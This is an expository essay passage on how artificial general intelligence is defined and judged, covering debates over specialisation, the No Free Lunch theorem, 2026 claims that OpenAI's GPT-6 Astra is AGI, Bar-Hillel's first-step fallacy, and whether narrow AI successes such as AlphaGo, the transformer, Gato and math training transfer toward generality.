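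Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, gives another example. About a million nerve fibres connect each eye to the brain. Suppose someone cut a baby's optic nerve and inserted a device that scrambled the fibres in a fixed random order. The brain would still receive all the information, but LeCun thinks the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the brain's wiring relies on neighbouring fibres carrying signals from neighbouring points on the retina. A learner that did not rely on this arrangement would learn equally well with scrambled and normal nerves, but it would probably need far more experience than a baby does to learn to see at all.

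Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, make a similar case with chess in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player ever, but writing a program that beats him isn't particularly difficult, so they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. Evolution gave people the skills they needed to survive in the physical world, and people feel that their intelligence is general because they can't perceive what they are unable to do.

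These examples show that human abilities have limits, but they show less about how broad those abilities are. Carlsen loses to Stockfish because he has less depth at chess, but he can also cook, read a contract and comfort a friend, which Stockfish can't do.

### What the No Free Lunch theorem does and doesn't prove

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorem covers methods that search for a good solution without checking the same option twice. All such methods do equally well when their results are averaged over all possible problems, with each problem counted equally.

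Suppose there are three closed boxes, and each either holds a prize or is empty, which makes eight possible arrangements. Every strategy finds a prize within two openings in six of the eight, whether it starts on the left, starts on the right or picks its second box after seeing what was in the first. One strategy can beat another only if some arrangements are more likely than others. If the left box usually holds a prize, it is better to start there.

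It follows that no method is best for every possible problem, as Goldfeder and colleagues say. They then restate the theorem as the claim that a system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. That is a reasonable argument against defining AGI as the ability to do anything computable, but it is a different argument, because the theorem isn't about energy. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer specialists, since their average over all possible problems is no better than that of generalists or random guessing.

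In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Chollet explains that the theorem has little bearing on real life because it assumes every conceivable problem is equally likely. Most conceivable problems have no pattern at all, but those that arise in our universe share many regularities, such as that nearby things tend to be alike. A learner that exploits these regularities can do well on a very wide range of real problems. Legg and Hutter's formula avoids the theorem similarly, by giving simple environments more weight.

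Yampolskiy wrongly argues that an AI could escape the theorem by containing many algorithms and choosing among them. The algorithms and the rule for choosing form one larger algorithm, whose average performance over all possible problems is the same as any other's.

There is better practical evidence for specialisation. Training one network on several tasks sometimes makes it worse at each, and DeepMind achieved its gains in protein prediction by designing AlphaFold for that task alone. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that "the AI that folds our proteins" should not be the one that folds our laundry. They allow an exception for a system that specialises internally, for example by sending each task to a dedicated part of its network, as some large models already do. They concede a lot with this exception, because a system that can fold both proteins and laundry well is broad by any measure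 based on results, whatever its internal design.

### General and universal intelligence

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied to LeCun on X in December 2025, and Elon Musk sided with Hassabis. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every computable environment. Hassabis called brains "extremely general", arguing that they could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

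Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, and can therefore handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is a good answer to the argument about what brains could do in principle. That argument would also apply to a home computer from the 1980s, which nobody thinks was generally intelligent but which could compute anything computable if it had unlimited memory.

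Hassabis's distinction doesn't depend on that argument. In ordinary English, "general" means covering a wide range rather than everything, as in "general store" or "general practitioner", and the AI researchers who adopted the word mostly used it that way. In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran says he suspects that much of the debate mixes up human intelligence with Turing's idea of a universal computer. He accepts that people are more general than thermostats or calculators, but he thinks corporations, Wikipedia and some neural networks are now so different from people that it makes no sense to ask which is more general.

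Yampolskiy's stricter usage is coherent, but it makes AGI and superintelligence the same thing, because a system that could learn anything learnable would outperform every person. He therefore needs another term, "human-level AI", for what most people mean by AGI.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues would rather replace the term AGI. They want a goal for AI research that is achievable, consistent and measurable, and they argue that every popular definition of AGI fails on at least one count. In their view, Legg and Hutter's definition covers too many environments to be achievable. Hendrycks and colleagues' is inconsistent because it calls the range of human abilities general. OpenAI's would require an ever-growing set of tests to measure.

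Their replacement is superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI). A system has SAI if it can adapt to outperform people at any task they can do, and to perform useful tasks they can't. The measure is how fast it learns new skills. A system with SAI doesn't need to know how to repair a boiler today, as long as it could quickly learn to do so better than a plumber.

They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's view of intelligence, but they refuse to call it general and don't want to measure progress against people. Yet their own definition requires the system to exceed people at everything, which is a higher bar than most definitions of AGI set. They also leave "useful" undefined, mentioning economic value and social agreement as candidates, so the old problem of deciding which tasks count remains. Their measure, speed, is ambiguous too, because it could refer to hours of training or to the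 number of examples. A company might shorten training by buying more chips, but its system would still need as many examples.

AlphaFold fits the proposal badly, even though it is the paper's main example of successful specialisation. The finished predictor can't learn anything else, so it would score no better for adaptability than Deep Blue or a pocket calculator. Astra would score much higher, because it learned unfamiliar games as it played them. That is awkward for Goldfeder and colleagues, who think the field has concentrated too heavily on models that produce text one piece at a time.

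They argue that such models become unreliable over long stretches because their errors compound. In LeCun's version, if the chance of an error at each step is e, the chance that all n steps are correct is (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a system would complete 1,000 steps correctly 37 per cent of the time, and 10,000 steps about once in 22,000 attempts. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the result. The second assumption doesn't hold for a programming agent that runs its code, sees a test fail and fixes the mistake.

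### The argument that general intelligence is already here

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a *Nature* commentary that some AI systems are already generally intelligent. They start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but think that people clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly doesn't. They consider the view that people lack general intelligence too remote from most discussion of AI, so they set it aside.

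Chen and his co-authors next ask for the same evidence from machines as from people. People judge whether someone understands through conversation and problem-solving, not by looking inside the person's head, and they become more confident as the evidence builds up. Chen and his co-authors think current language models have supplied more evidence of this kind than anyone demands of an individual person.

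They also argue that the usual objections hold machines to a higher standard than people. Models state falsehoods confidently, but people have false memories. Models need far more examples than children do, but a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level is as good as one who took a year. The chess comparison works if intelligence is a level of skill, but Chollet argues that it is the efficiency of learning, and by that definition the player who took a year has shown more intelligence.

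The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to judging people and machines by the same evidence. Shoppers can recognise fruit at a glance, but if they knew someone had been making convincing imitations, it would be rational to look more closely. Likewise, the fact that a human brain produced an answer is relevant, because we already know a lot about what human brains can do.

A driving test shows why he is right. An examiner watches a learner for perhaps 40 minutes and doesn't check whether they would brake for a pedestrian in a costume, because anyone who can drive would. An examiner of driverless cars couldn't assume that. A machine therefore has to pass more tests than a person before we can be equally confident in it, even if the standard of intelligence is the same for both. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* warns that tests can also underestimate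 intelligence, when a test-taker does badly only because the procedure is unfamiliar.

Maudlin also says that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce generally good answers without being as large as Block's lookup table. But that assumes the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

### Autonomy and embodiment

Chen and his co-authors concede that language models don't set their own goals, and that even programming agents usually wait for a user to give them a task. They reply that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. The Oracle of Delphi, if it had given accurate answers, would have been intelligent even though it spoke only when asked.

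Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, thinks this conclusion is hasty, though he stresses that he is not an expert. He thinks it plausible that a generally intelligent system must carry knowledge from one domain to another, form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them flexibly. The oracle example shows at most that a system can be intelligent without doing these things, not that it would be *generally* intelligent.

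Part of Conner's condition is testable. Astra worked out for itself how to win the ARC-AGI-3 games, but the games' designers had given each one a goal to find. Deciding what is worth doing when nobody has built in an answer is harder to test, and people disagree about whether it is an intellectual ability.

Chen and his co-authors think that requiring an intelligent system to have a body reflects a bias in favour of humans. They say that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. Daniel Story points out that their own definition of general intelligence is based on the tasks humans can do. If controlling a body is one of those tasks, the alien may be intelligent without meeting their definition. They could fix this by restricting the definition to non-physical tasks, as many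 recent definitions do.

Conner doesn't think Hawking is a fair example, because Hawking had a body and acted autonomously. Conner thinks the more serious reason for requiring embodiment is that a system may need to act and respond to feedback from its surroundings. A body is one way to get that feedback. A system that can only answer questions gets very little, but an agent that runs software gets some.

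Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that the commentary weakens the historical meaning of AGI (*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of their reply in *Nature*). They say the term originally meant flexible competence that carries over to new situations, and that good results on well-known benchmarks don't establish it. They are right about the founders of the AGI community, who required a system to solve problems its makers hadn't known about. They also call economic definitions a recent attempt to redefine the term, but Nilsson proposed his employment test in 2005, though as a test for what he called human-level AI.

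### The claims made for Astra

None of these critics had seen Astra when they wrote. OpenAI launched it on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended his briefing with the words quoted in its title. He said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Earlier in the year he had said he was "basically 70 to 80% there", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. OpenAI made no formal claim in its launch materials that it had reached AGI.

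On 6 September Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips on which many AI models run, posted "AGI has arrived." He had said much the same in March, so it's hard to see what was new in September. *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* (Jacobs, 2026) describes the earlier claim. The podcaster Lex Fridman had asked Huang when an AI would be able to start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang answered that it could do so now, because Fridman hadn't said the company had to last, but he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

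Neither man named a definition or a test, so others have supplied them. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* uses the definition in OpenAI's charter, which is about autonomy and economically valuable work. Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor had scored 65.7 per cent and taken 75 minutes. On AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow, Astra scored 41.4 per cent. These figures show progress toward the charter's definition but not that Astra meets it, because they cover only some kinds of work and include no score for human workers.

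The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, published a broader comparison on 10 September. The society listed tests that researchers have proposed since Turing and looked for Astra's results on each. The strongest direct result is on ARC-AGI-3, where Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on most levels. OpenAI also reports that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 57.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, when it could use tools.

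The evidence for other tests comes from earlier GPT models. These tests include Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which requires a system to create something its designers can't explain. Some abilities have no comparable results. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports the society's conclusion that the published evidence doesn't yet establish that Astra is AGI, and adds that an untested ability shouldn't be counted as a failure. Some of the proposed tests don't suit a language model. The coffee test, for example, needs a robot, so the result would depend heavily on which robot Astra controlled.

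The society also distinguishes Astra from OpenAI's other systems. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra helped to formalise and check it, so the result is evidence of what OpenAI can build rather than of Astra's own abilities.

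### Marcus's dissent and later verdicts

Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that he accepts Astra is a real advance in areas such as programming, but argues that it still does not meet conventional definitions of AGI.

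Marcus prefers to judge Astra by the ten tasks in his 2024 bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. The two agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. In his first reaction to Astra, quoted in the Physics Forums discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded on any of the ten.

Forrester, a consultancy, makes the fair complaint that several of the tasks describe superintelligence. Three of the ten are to write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar and make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. A system that could do the other seven would still need one of these to reach eight. Forrester also points out that Marcus had earlier helped to write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult.

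Forrester's analysts consider Astra an early form of competent AGI. They base this on its learning, collaboration and tool building, but admit that its learning lasts only for a session and its collaboration is unreliable. "Competent AGI" has a different meaning in DeepMind's grid, which relies on percentiles.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, says in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that ARC-AGI-3 measures only a specific part of intelligence, and that the G in AGI "probably means there will never be a single test". The debate was still going on when OpenAI abandoned its planned release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that researchers warn Astra's record scores reflect the test set-up more than general intelligence.

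It helps to apply the rival standards to a person as well as to Astra:

| Standard | An ordinary adult | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Can learn anything that another agent can learn (Yampolskiy) | fails | not shown |
| Can adapt to exceed people at every human task (Goldfeder and colleagues) | fails | not shown |
| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | fails | not shown |
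| Succeeds at eight of ten tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | almost certainly fails | no known success at launch |
| Shows the evidence people accept from one another (Chen and co-authors) | passes | passes, if earlier models did |

An ordinary adult meets only the last standard. Someone who says that Astra isn't AGI may therefore be holding it to a standard that no individual person meets. Failing such a standard doesn't show that Astra lacks anything an ordinary person has. To show that, a critic would have to name the missing ability, such as remembering next month what it learned today.

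### Whether to drop the concept

One response is to stop aiming at AGI. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) describe six "traps" that they think talk of AGI makes worse. For example, a shared word makes researchers believe they agree on a goal when they don't. Vague goals lead to experiments in which almost any result could seem to support the hypothesis. Definitions that look technical conceal judgments about which abilities matter. Money or luck can also lead researchers to adopt goals with little merit.

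They call another trap "generality debt", meaning the use of a tool's flexibility as an excuse to postpone deciding what it is for. They list eight things researchers mean by "general", including doing many tasks, accepting many kinds of data and performing well on data unlike the training data. Two laboratories could both announce a more general model when one had only added images and the other had improved at unfamiliar problems.

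Goldfeder and colleagues call most definitions of AGI inconsistent. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't make that claim, and they compare AGI with privacy and fairness, which people also define in conflicting ways and still find useful. They object to making AGI the main goal of a whole field, and recommend many specific goals instead. If researchers need a single goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. People disagree about what that means at least as much as they disagree about AGI, but nobody is likely to think a benchmark can measure it.

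Even if researchers abandoned AGI as a goal, people would still need to decide whether it had been achieved. Jacobs notes that contracts between OpenAI and Microsoft have depended on whether anyone has achieved AGI, and a court settling a dispute over that condition would have to rule on it.

### Whether the concept is only vague

Another view is that AGI is a sound concept with a vague boundary. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving took this position in June 2026, and held that the vagueness matters more as systems approach the boundary. Chen and his co-authors also think that clear cases are enough to make the concept usable. Similarly, nobody can say at exactly what height a man becomes tall, but everyone agrees that a man of two metres is tall.

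This explains why the dispute has become much sharper. In 1997 nobody needed a precise definition of AGI to see that Deep Blue didn't qualify, because it fell far short of every definition. Of the four test cases, Astra is the first whose classification depends on which definition is used.

Vagueness can't fully explain the disagreement about AGI. Height is a single quantity, so people who disagree about who is tall can still agree on who is taller. AGI is more like physical fitness. A marathon runner and a weightlifter can each claim to be fitter because they are talking about different abilities, and choosing an exact pass mark wouldn't settle it. Similarly, Marcus wants flexibility in new situations, while OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economic performance, and a system could improve a great deal on one without improving on the other.

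### Rules for judging a claim

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposes to make such choices explicit. Its author, J. E. Aguilera Briones, doesn't add another definition of AGI. He sets out five criteria for deciding whether an existing definition is fit for public judgments:

- **Testability:** whether independent judges could agree on whether a system has passed.
- **Breadth:** whether the definition fixes a wide range of domains in advance, or requires success in conditions the system wasn't prepared for.
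- **Autonomy:** whether it states clearly if the system must set its own goals. Either answer is acceptable, but silence isn't.
- **Comparison:** whether it says which people, or what other standard, the system has to match.
- **Stability:** whether a verdict will mean the same thing after someone revises the test.

He grades five kinds of definition on each:

| Kind of definition | Testability | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
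|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats people at a chosen set of tasks | partial | low | low | low | low |
| Does most paid work (OpenAI's charter) | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial |
| Places systems on levels (DeepMind's grid) | partial | high | high | partial | partial |
| Matches an educated adult's profile (Hendrycks and colleagues) | high | high | partial | high | partial |
| Learns new skills efficiently (Chollet) | high | high | partial | high | partial |

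A separate, unscored audit records who wrote the definition, who profits from a verdict, who certifies the verdict, who can check or appeal it, and who may change the rules. A definition isn't wrong just because its author stands to gain from the verdict, but the public should know about that interest.

Aguilera Briones applies the framework to a typical claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim can succeed only under the first kind of definition in the table, which lets the person making the claim choose the tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues also use a well-educated adult as their standard, but they require a system to match the adult's whole profile of abilities, and the models they tested didn't.

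These grades are one person's judgments, and he acknowledges that independent judges still need to try the framework. His evidence is also from 2024 and 2025. For Chollet's kind of definition, he relies on the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 contest results, which Opus 5 has since far exceeded, so this part of the trial needs repeating with newer models.

The framework is still useful for the September claims. An auditor can't grade Brockman's and Huang's statements, because neither man said what he meant by AGI, but would record that both their companies stand to gain from a positive verdict. Someone could make either claim testable by specifying a definition, a list of tasks and an independent judge.

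The framework doesn't determine which definition to choose, because the choice depends on what the definition is for. Aguilera Briones designed his criteria for public rulings on whether AGI has arrived, like those a contract or regulation might require. He accepts that a forecaster would want a definition tied to measurable trends, and that someone who needs early warning of danger might sensibly choose one that sometimes produces false alarms.

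## Whether narrow successes are progress toward general intelligence

A definition of AGI determines what would count as reaching it, but not whether a system that falls short is progress toward it. People often describe an AI success as a first step. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, collects examples: commentators called Deep Blue the first step of an AI revolution, IBM called its quiz-playing system Watson a first step into "cognitive systems", and GPT-3 was described as a step toward general intelligence. She thinks these descriptions rest on the fallacy that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, a criticism that predates all three systems.

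### The first-step fallacy

The debate began with machine translation. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and logician, organised the field's first international conference at MIT in 1952. According to his *The Future of Machine Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1962), the work started very well. Researchers simulated by hand a program that did little more than replace each Russian word with one or more English ones, and a patient expert in the subject could usually make good sense of the output. Researchers then solved thousands of other problems. Bar-Hillel (1960) recalls that many of his colleagues came to believe a working system was "just around the corner". He thought this was an illusion, because the many problems they had solved were the easy ones.

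He later generalised the point as "the fallacy of the first step". According to the summary in Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023), getting from not doing something at all to doing it badly is usually much quicker than getting from doing it badly to doing it well. People who see a computer do something for the first time tend to assume that it will do it well if they wait.

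Bar-Hillel planned to illustrate this at a conference in October 1967 with the example of a computer that plays the first six or seven moves of a chess game well but may not be able to play the rest. The day before his talk, Seymour Papert of MIT told the audience that his colleague Richard Greenblatt had written a program as good as a talented player with two years' experience. Bar-Hillel publicly admitted that he had been wrong, and later went to MIT to play against the program. It made standard opening moves, each within about a second. On the tenth move, he deliberately played a move no expert would recommend. The program ran for a minute and a half and then made such a bad move that he was clearly going to win.

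The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI research since the 1960s, adopted Bar-Hillel's term. In a passage that Mitchell quotes, he defined the fallacy as the claim that researchers have been "inching along a continuum at the end of which is AI" ever since their first programs, so that even a trivial improvement counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

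Bar-Hillel's version is about how much work remains, whereas the monkey analogy is about going the wrong way. The monkey can't reach the moon because no tree is tall enough, and skill at climbing doesn't help anyone build a rocket. Its measured height would still improve steadily, since each branch brings it slightly closer to the moon.

### What the argument proves

The argument proves that an early success is not enough to show that an approach will keep working. That also requires a reason to think the remaining problems resemble the ones already solved. In Bar-Hillel's game they didn't, because the program took its opening moves from a prepared list. Those moves were no evidence of how it would play once the list ran out.

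The argument does not prove that progress on narrow tasks will stop short of general intelligence. Chess programs kept improving after 1967, and in 1997 one of them beat the world champion. The example of a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon is persuasive partly because everyone already knows how people got there. Nobody knows how far work on narrow systems can take AI.

Papert (1968) makes a similar objection in his very bad-tempered reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He accuses Dreyfus of concluding that no program could do something because Dreyfus himself could not imagine how one could. He ridicules, among others, the argument that a computer could not move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. In 2024 a DeepMind robot won 13 of its 29 matches against human players. But Papert had been careless in the opposite direction when he vouched for Greenblatt's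 program.

Given this fallacy, anyone who calls a system a step toward AGI has to explain why the next steps will be similar, and critics who call it a dead end have to name the obstacle.

### Common sense, the obstacle they named

Bar-Hillel did name one, which was background knowledge. His best-known example is the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story about a boy who finds his toy box. The pen must be a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen, but neither a dictionary nor a grammar contains that fact. He thought computers could not have such knowledge and called completely automating translation "wholly utopian".

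Bar-Hillel was equally critical of the first proposal to program common sense. In 1959 John McCarthy described a program that would work out how to get to the airport by reasoning from facts about desks, cars and roads. In comments reprinted in *Foundations of scientific research* (2012), Bar-Hillel suggested that the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He thought there was an enormous gap between McCarthy's general programme and his simple example, and so doubted that anyone had taken even the first step towards closing it.

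Dreyfus (1998) preferred an example in which Janet wants to buy Jack a kite for his birthday, but a friend warns her that he already has one and will make her take it back. He points out that any four-year-old knows she would return the new kite. A programmer could add a rule that people don't want two things of the same kind, but the rule fails for dollar bills, marbles and cookies. Those exceptions have exceptions, since a child can have too many marbles. Minsky once thought that about 100,000 facts would be enough for common sense. Lenat's Cyc project passed that number long ago without achieving it.

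The critics looked right for decades. Macklovitch (1995) reviewed Bar-Hillel's predictions after some 35 years and judged that they had largely come true. Language models have since come to handle such examples routinely. Winograd schemas test this ability with sentences like the one about the kite, in which only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to. In 2019 the best models scored about 90 per cent on them, close to the human score. The models learned the facts they needed from text, without anyone entering them by hand.

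Bar-Hillel had considered using machines that learn and dismissed the idea as premature at best, which was a fair judgment in 1962. In the same article he wrote that translation was unlikely to escape its impasse "without a radical change in the whole approach". Training large networks on huge amounts of text was such a change. He and Dreyfus were therefore mostly right about the hand-written rules they criticised, but a different approach overcame this impasse.

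How much of the obstacle remains depends on what common sense includes. In 2021 Mitchell included infants' basic knowledge of space, time, causes, objects and other people, and the ability to form abstractions and draw analogies. She wrote that no one yet knew how to give machines these things. Leading models now solve nearly all of the first version of the ARC-AGI puzzles, which require much of the same core knowledge, but this isn't evidence that a robot could tidy an unfamiliar kitchen. Mitchell's paper also opens with the driverless cars that companies had promised for 2020 and failed to deliver. Waymo's cars have since arrived, so progress also continued there, though several years behind schedule.

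### Four things "progress" can mean

The monkey is also too simple an example, because an early machine can contribute to a later one without resembling it. The Wright brothers' first flight in 1903 covered 37 metres, and wings are useless on the moon. Yet aviation supplied the space programme with materials, instruments, engineers and test pilots, including Neil Armstrong. A narrow AI system can likewise contribute to AGI in more than one way, and each way needs its own test:

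| What the narrow system contributes | Test |
|---|---|
| A method | Builders of broader systems use it without redesigning most of it |
| A component | A general system completes tasks with it that it fails without it |
| Evidence about what intelligence requires | The result contradicts something that informed people had predicted |
| Money, hardware and people | These would not have come otherwise, and some of them go into broader systems |

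A method is easier to reuse if it wasn't designed for a single problem. *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (2018) describes how, after an impasse in the 1980s, researchers increasingly moved from writing programs for loosely defined problems to designing algorithms for precisely defined mathematical ones. Such an algorithm works on every problem that has the right mathematical form.

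A component can make a general system more useful without bringing the general part any closer, as a calculator does for an accountant.

A result is better evidence if people predicted it beforehand, since anyone can find a lesson in a result after seeing it. Negative results can meet this standard as easily as positive ones.

The test for money, hardware and people is the hardest to apply, because it requires knowing what would have happened without the success.

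### Calculators, Deep Blue and AlphaFold

Even calculators have contributed to AI. Language models make mistakes when they multiply long numbers unaided, so access to a calculator lets them finish tasks they would otherwise fail. Calculators also led to new hardware, since Intel developed the first commercial microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, for a Japanese company's desk calculators. Video games later did the same, and the network that started the deep learning boom in 2012 ran on two graphics cards made for gamers. So a machine can help bring about AGI without being intelligent itself or partway to AGI in the sense that Dreyfus attacked.

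Deep Blue contributed few methods. Its basic search procedure was decades old, and its evaluation terms and special-purpose chips worked only for chess. It also isn't useful as a component of a more general system, because Stockfish plays better and runs on a phone.

Deep Blue's victory refuted Hofstadter's prediction about chess. This evidence was progress in knowing what intelligence requires, but the victory mostly just removed chess from the list of milestones. The publicity also encouraged IBM to look for another public challenge, which led to Watson, a second specialised system.

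AlphaFold is an excellent component for a general system, which can use it to answer questions about protein shapes that the system could not answer alone. AlphaFold took more methods from other areas of AI than it contributed to them. AlphaFold 2 depends heavily on attention, a technique from language processing, and AlphaFold 3 added a technique from image generators. AlphaFold's success is good evidence that a network can learn a task for which nobody has a procedure, but we learn more from it about proteins than about general intelligence.

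### From AlphaGo to MuZero

DeepMind's game programs make a better case for narrow work, because each one needed less help from people than the last.

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, four games to one in 2016. DeepMind had first trained a network to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions, and then improved it by having it play against itself. Another network estimated who was winning. During a game, AlphaGo searched ahead along the moves the first network rated as likely. Its designers also gave it information specific to Go, such as whether a common type of capture would work.

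AlphaGo Zero (2017) used no human games and saw only the stones on the board. It began by playing at random. Before each move it ran a search, which usually found a better move than the network alone would have picked. DeepMind then trained the network to predict both the search's choice and the winner of the game, and the improved network made the next search better. After three days of training, the program beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.

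Later in 2017, AlphaZero dropped the remaining features designed specifically for Go. For example, AlphaGo Zero had used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board changes nothing important, which isn't true of chess. AlphaZero still needed the rules of each game, because a program can't search ahead unless it can work out what position each move leads to.

MuZero (2019) did not use the game's rules in its search. It learned from experience to predict what matters for choosing a move: the immediate reward, the moves worth considering, and the likely final result. It then searched through these predictions instead of real positions. DeepMind still supplied the legal moves in the current position.

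| Program | What DeepMind removed | What it played |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | nothing yet | Go |
| AlphaGo Zero | human games and hand-made descriptions of the board | Go |
| AlphaZero | the remaining design specific to Go | Go, chess and shogi |
| MuZero | the rules used in searching ahead | Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games |

This sequence clearly passes the test for methods. DeepMind later reused the methods outside games, applying MuZero to video compression and building a system modeled on AlphaZero that proves mathematical theorems.

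However, the trained programs stayed narrow because each game still needed its own network. MuZero's main Atari results took 20 billion frames per game, which is more than ten years of continuous play at normal speed. The method also depends on a clear score and millions of attempts, which are available in games, programming and formal proofs but not in running a hospital.

### A method built for translation

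The transformer, the most widely reused method in current AI, came from machine translation, the field that Bar-Hillel thought had reached an impasse. Researchers, most of them at Google, introduced it in 2017 as a network for translating English into German and French.

Earlier translation networks read a sentence one word at a time. Information about the first words had to be carried through many steps, and the steps could not run in parallel. For each word, a transformer calculates how relevant every other word is and mixes in more information from the more relevant ones. This is called attention. In the story about the toy box, the network's representation of "pen" can draw directly on "toy" and "box". During training, the calculations for all the words in a text can run at the same time, which suits graphics chips and makes it practical to train on enormous amounts of text.

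In 2018 OpenAI trained a transformer to predict the next word in ordinary text and called the result GPT, for "generative pre-trained transformer". The name has lasted through GPT-6 Astra. Other researchers used transformers for images, speech, robot control and, with AlphaFold 2, predicting protein structures.

None of this was visible in the transformer's 2017 results, which improved on the best earlier English–German systems by about two points on a 100-point scale of translation quality. The transformer was later used in nearly every area of AI, whereas the method behind Deep Blue's much more famous win over Kasparov led to almost no further progress. How impressive a narrow result looks is therefore a poor guide to how much it will contribute.

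The transformer doesn't refute Dreyfus, either. Its inventors used it for translation, but language models came from other people training it to do something else, not from steady improvements in translation.

### How much Gato transferred

Gato, a transformer that DeepMind trained on 604 tasks, was a direct attempt to put many narrow skills into one system. It converted text, images, button presses and robot arm movements into one long sequence and learned to predict what came next. It scored at least half as well as an expert on more than 450 of the tasks.

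That result shows breadth, but a network could do 604 tasks either because learning each one helped with the others or just because it had room for them all. To find out, the designers left a few tasks out of training, then gave the trained network demonstrations of each and compared it with a network that had no previous training.

The results were mixed. Earlier training helped Gato learn to swing a pole upright on a moving cart, but not to play the Atari game Boxing. A network without that training did better at Boxing, possibly because the game looks so unlike the rest of the training data. Using a robot arm, Gato stacked unfamiliar shapes successfully about half the time, roughly as often as a network trained only on stacking. Gato also needed further training to learn a new task, because it could not take in enough of a demonstration at once to learn from that alone.

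Gato therefore showed that one network can hold many skills without much loss, but gave only weak evidence that the skills support one another.

### Does training in mathematics help with anything else?

Language models allow a cleaner test of transfer. Developers have put great effort into making them better at mathematics because a computer can check the answers. If this also made the models better at other things, the narrow work would be fairly direct progress toward generality.

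Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 openly available models that were good at mathematics. They compared each model with its version from before the special training on three groups of tests: mathematics, other reasoning (such as science questions, programming and planning), and tasks that need little reasoning (such as following instructions and answering questions about a conversation). Most of the models' gains in mathematics did not carry over to other areas.

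The training method predicted transfer better than the models' size or design. Some developers had used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model is trained to reproduce worked solutions, often from a stronger model. Others had used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and gets a reward when the final answer is right. The models trained by reinforcement learning transferred much better.

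To check this, Huan and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen3-14B-Base, in both ways on the same 47,000 or so mathematics problems. The average scores were:

| Version | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

The paper prints 60.0 instead of 51.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores behind that figure average 51.0.

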